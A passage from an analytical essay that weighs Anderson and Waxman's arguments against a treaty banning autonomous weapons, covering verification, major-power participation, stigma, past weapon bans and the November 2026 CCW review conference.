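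These precedents show that a ban can succeed without inspectors, but they are weaker support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Most of the banned weapons leave physical evidence, such as a mine in the ground or a characteristic wound, but a bullet from gun B leaves the same wound as one from gun A. States also give up a weapon more easily when they don't much need it, and Gubrud and Altmann themselves expected some autonomous weapons to be of high military importance.

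### Checking the co-authors' alternative

Waxman and his co-author's plan, common standards applied through weapons review, has the same verification problem. An outsider who cannot tell whether a gun needs a guard's approval to fire has even less chance of telling whether its software distinguishes civilians from combatants well enough to be lawful.

Anderson and Waxman partly conceded this in 2013, writing that their proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties". Defence officials would want to disclose almost nothing, for fear of revealing capabilities or helping rivals copy a system. They also granted that public discussion of distinction and proportionality might not be useful when the systems differ only in their code.

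Their answer was the openness about standards and procedures already in their plan. They argued that the United States should resist its habit of secrecy because it has an interest in shaping the standards other countries will follow. Human Rights Watch thought it unrealistic to expect governments to overcome their secrecy. Even if they did, a published procedure would show that a state has a review process, not that gun B passed it or that the reviewers were honest. In 2014 the co-authors themselves wrote that many details of national rules would have to remain secret.

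Reviews also require significant technical and financial resources, as Boulanin noted in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He saw this as a strong reason for states to cooperate and share information, partly to reduce the cost of testing. States that cannot afford a thorough review may depend on what the seller tells them.

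One of the co-authors' suggestions is open to the objection they raise against a ban. In the 2014 article, they proposed that an eventual international instrument might require every autonomous weapon to have a human override or a mechanism that disables it. But ten pages earlier, they had argued that anyone who can build a weapon with an override can probably reprogram it to remove the human role. An inspector would have as much trouble confirming that an override is permanent as confirming that a gun always waits for its human guard before firing.

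Waxman and his co-author could reply that their plan needs less verification because it requires less of states. States already have to obey the laws of war, and many have their own reasons to want weapons that hit the right targets. Supporters of a ban can make a similar argument, since states gave up dumdum bullets without inspections. The better defence of the co-authors' plan is that undetected cheating would put other states at less of a disadvantage, since they would not have given up autonomous weapons themselves.

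## Whether the major military powers would join

Even a treaty with a clear definition and good inspections would achieve little if the states best able to build autonomous weapons did not join. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman expected limits on the weapons to find "wide superficial acceptance" among states that were not fighting, but "little traction" otherwise. A year later they wrote that limits on the weapons would lack traction among "those most likely to develop and use them".

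They argued in part that Asian allies worried about China might want the United States to adopt the technology faster, because these allies expected China to have fewer scruples about it. Other allies would welcome anything that extended the reach of American forces. A US government that wanted to join a ban would therefore face opposition from its allies.

Anderson and Waxman also thought rivals would create demand for autonomy even in states that would prefer to do without it. They imagined that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would build and sell a weapon that shoots at anyone who is firing and cannot take account of civilians nearby. The United States would consider such a weapon illegal and would not deploy it, but American soldiers might have to face it. Defending against it might require reacting faster than a human can, and so more autonomy in American systems. They expected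 such weapons because "autonomous and unlawful is easy", whereas a lawful autonomous weapon is hard to build for a difficult environment like a town.

### What happened to earlier bans

They also argued from history that when a new weapon gives one side a large advantage, others tend to adopt it. A ban on the weapon may then erode, leaving only rules about how armies can use it. The table lists the main cases, most of them from the footnotes to the 2012 essay.

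| Weapon | Attempt to prohibit or restrict it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbow | A church council banned its use between Christians in 1139 | Mixed results at best |
| Military aircraft | A 1899 declaration banned dropping projectiles from balloons, and jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 | Air forces bombed on a huge scale in the Second World War |
| Submarine | Diplomats tried to abolish it, then agreed in 1930 that crews must get to safety before a submarine sinks their ship | The 1930 rule proved impracticable in the Second World War |
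| Poison gas | A 1899 declaration and the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use | Armies used it heavily in the First World War and only occasionally afterwards |
| Antipersonnel landmine | The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned it outright | More than 160 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China |

Anderson and Waxman granted that the ban on gas had survived "with very considerable effectiveness", despite Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Saddam Hussein's against Iran and the Kurds. In 2013 they also wrote that many people would call the landmine treaty quite successful, but they considered it "very much the exception rather than the rule".

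They did not explain why the ban on gas held when the others failed, and the reason matters for autonomous weapons. Treaty membership explains little, because Italy and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol and used gas anyway, while the United States, which did not ratify it until 1975, did not use gas in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation fits the record better. Italy attacked an enemy that could not respond with gas, while Germany and the Allies both held large stocks of it and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Gas was also less useful than its inventors had hoped, since troops could wear masks and the wind could change.

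If such a ban depends on the threat of retaliation, the campaign's proposal is weaker than the gas ban in one respect. The Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of gas, so states could keep it as a deterrent. Human Rights Watch also wanted to prohibit the development and production of autonomous weapons, so a state that complied could not threaten to retaliate in kind, though it could still respond with other weapons or with sanctions.

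The history also suggests that the major powers might give up some autonomous weapons and keep others. Navies kept submarines because nothing else did the same job. Automated missile defence is probably just as hard to replace, since a human cannot react in time. A machine that hunts individual people through a town has more substitutes, including a similar machine with a human approving each shot, so an army would lose less by giving it up.

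### The advantage to states that stay out

In 2014 Anderson and colleagues added that a ban might do harm by giving "a clear advantage in autonomous weapon technology" to states that refused to join, or that joined and cheated. Cheating would be especially tempting because it would be so hard for outsiders to detect.

This argument assumes that some states comply while their rivals do not. If the United States, Russia and China all stayed out, the treaty would give none of them an advantage over the other two. It would disadvantage smaller members that border a powerful non-member.

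Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine, which is a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty makes no provision for that. The five governments had complied for years, and had destroyed their stockpiles or never held any, but they left when the threat from Russia came to seem more important than the treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons would put the same states in the same position, and they would probably be giving up a more valuable weapon.

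States could write the treaty so that it binds nobody until named powers have ratified it. This would protect members from having to disarm alone, but it would also give each named power a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has such a clause, and it has still not entered into force.

### Whether stigma reaches states outside a treaty

Supporters of a ban never claimed that every major power would sign at once. In its 2016 reply to critics, Human Rights Watch argued that an absolute ban would attach the greatest possible stigma to autonomous weapons and so influence even states that did not join. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which veterans of the landmine campaign helped found, has relied on the same idea. Once most of the world has outlawed a weapon, a government that uses it has to justify itself to its allies, voters and officers, and manufacturers lose customers.

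Waxman and his co-author partly accepted this mechanism. They wanted shared standards partly because these would "raise the political and diplomatic costs to adversaries" of building, selling or using unlawful autonomous weapons. They also recommended that the United States declare its own standards publicly, as it had done for landmines and cluster munitions, two weapons covered by treaties it had not joined. The two sides disagreed about which rules could create enough pressure. Waxman and his co-author thought the standards had to develop from the practice of states that build the weapons, while the campaign thought a clear prohibition would create more stigma than a standard with many conditions.

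American conduct on landmines gives the campaign some support. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the end of 2024, the United States is known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama ruled out using them outside the Korean peninsula, and his administration described this as a step towards complying with the treaty. But the treaty cannot explain all of the restraint, because Congress stopped exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The public campaign against mines had begun by then, so perhaps the stigma came first and the treaty strengthened it.

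The restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump lifted the Korea restriction in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine is stronger evidence against the campaign, since nearly three decades of stigma had little visible effect on a government that thought it needed the weapon. Waxman and his co-authors feared roughly this pattern, in which a ban restrains the more scrupulous powers but not the others.

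Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of children who had lost legs, and anyone could recognise a mine as the cause. Those seeking a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons have no victims to point to yet. Even after an attack, outsiders might not know whether a human or a machine chose the target.

### From "ineffective" to "too early"

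Waxman and his co-authors became less confident over time that a ban would fail. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman concluded that any global ban "will be ineffective" in stopping the states that would be most dangerous with these weapons. By 2014 Anderson and colleagues thought that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", though they did not mean a ban. They also rejected a proposal by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for a moratorium on weapons programmes while states agreed on a framework.

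In 2017 Anderson and Waxman declined to predict whether the CCW talks would produce a protocol. They accepted that regulating the weapons "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a CCW protocol. By then they objected mainly to negotiating it too early.

Waxman and his coauthor, Kenneth Anderson, thought formal negotiations push governments into public positions that are hard to abandon. They also thought that diplomats with no actual weapons to examine tend to write very general rules, which the laws of war already contain, and that new technology may soon make more specific rules obsolete. They wanted any treaty to come after the informal talks they had proposed, and to contain only what states had already come to accept.

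This objection is more plausible than the flat prediction of 2013, but states that wait may understand the technology better but also be less willing to restrict it. The 2014 article describes the chance to write rules before armies field the weapons in large numbers as "probably short-lived". A state that has no autonomous weapons gives up only a future option when it signs a ban. Ten years later, it may have factories, trained units and war plans that depend on them.

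Waiting also assumes that governments will be reasonably honest in talks with each other, and Anderson and Waxman doubted that they would be. They thought that some countries had supported the UN discussions partly to slow down the United States, which was ahead. They also expected some advanced military powers to press their rivals to accept meaningful human control while secretly building autonomous weapons themselves. If they were right, that is a problem for their own plan as well as the campaign's, because a government that would lie about a treaty would presumably also lie in an informal exchange of best practices.

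The United States has since tried something close to their plan. In February 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not, so informal standards have not brought in all the major powers either.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW meet every few years for a review conference, which can set up negotiations on a new protocol. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Four weeks earlier, 50 states led by Ireland had asked it for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year.

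Support for some kind of action was much wider than that. On 29 October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and the Guardian later reported that more than 100 were pushing for new law. The International Committee of the Red Cross had counted more than 70 that supported starting negotiations. The totals fall as the commitment gets firmer, from 163 states for a resolution to 50 for a particular timetable. Even so, a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

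Russia did the most to block legal rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused on the last night to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Bot Mutiny reported that the United States and Israel had also opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument before the conference began. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, which is close to what Waxman and his co-authors had recommended.

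China and India had shown reluctance earlier. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them narrowly, as machines that nobody could stop once they had started. The ban would therefore have covered almost nothing an army would want. This resembles what the co-authors expected in 2017, except that China did it openly. India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, when China abstained and the United States voted in favour.

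The talks ended on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session. States agreed only to work out an instrument that every party could accept and that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which again drew on the Guardian. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they will keep talking until 2028. Formally, the new mandate goes slightly further than the expert group's previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Løvold points out that the instrument's content and legal status remain open, so a reluctant state will have further chances to delay a binding protocol.

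This is good evidence for the co-authors' view of Russia and, to a lesser degree, of the United States. It is stronger because the experts' draft was mild. The draft mostly restated existing law and fell far short of the ban that the campaign wanted in 2012. States that will not commit to negotiating such a treaty are unlikely to join a stricter one. The American position is harder to judge because Russia's refusal alone was enough to block the mandate, so nobody found out whether the United States would have blocked it without Russia.

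The co-authors' expectations about allies were less accurate. France, Germany and Italy were among the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate, and all three are NATO members with large arms industries. Britain did not back the request. The division therefore did not simply depend on whether a state fights wars, although a government can ask for negotiations and still reject the resulting treaty.

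Because the conference decided by consensus, it could agree only on what its most reluctant party would accept. Its outcome therefore does not show what a treaty among willing states could achieve. States have made such treaties before. After a 1996 CCW review conference agreed only on limited restrictions for landmines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed the Ottawa Convention in 1997. States did much the same for cluster munitions in 2008. They can also negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons that way, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it.

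A treaty on autonomous weapons that the major powers did not join would probably affect the United States more than Russia. American forces fight alongside allies and buy parts from them. If France, Germany and Italy joined, their companies might have to stop supplying parts for banned weapons, and their officers might refuse to take part in operations that used those weapons. Russia depends much less on the states that want a treaty, and has already lost most of their goodwill through its war in Ukraine.
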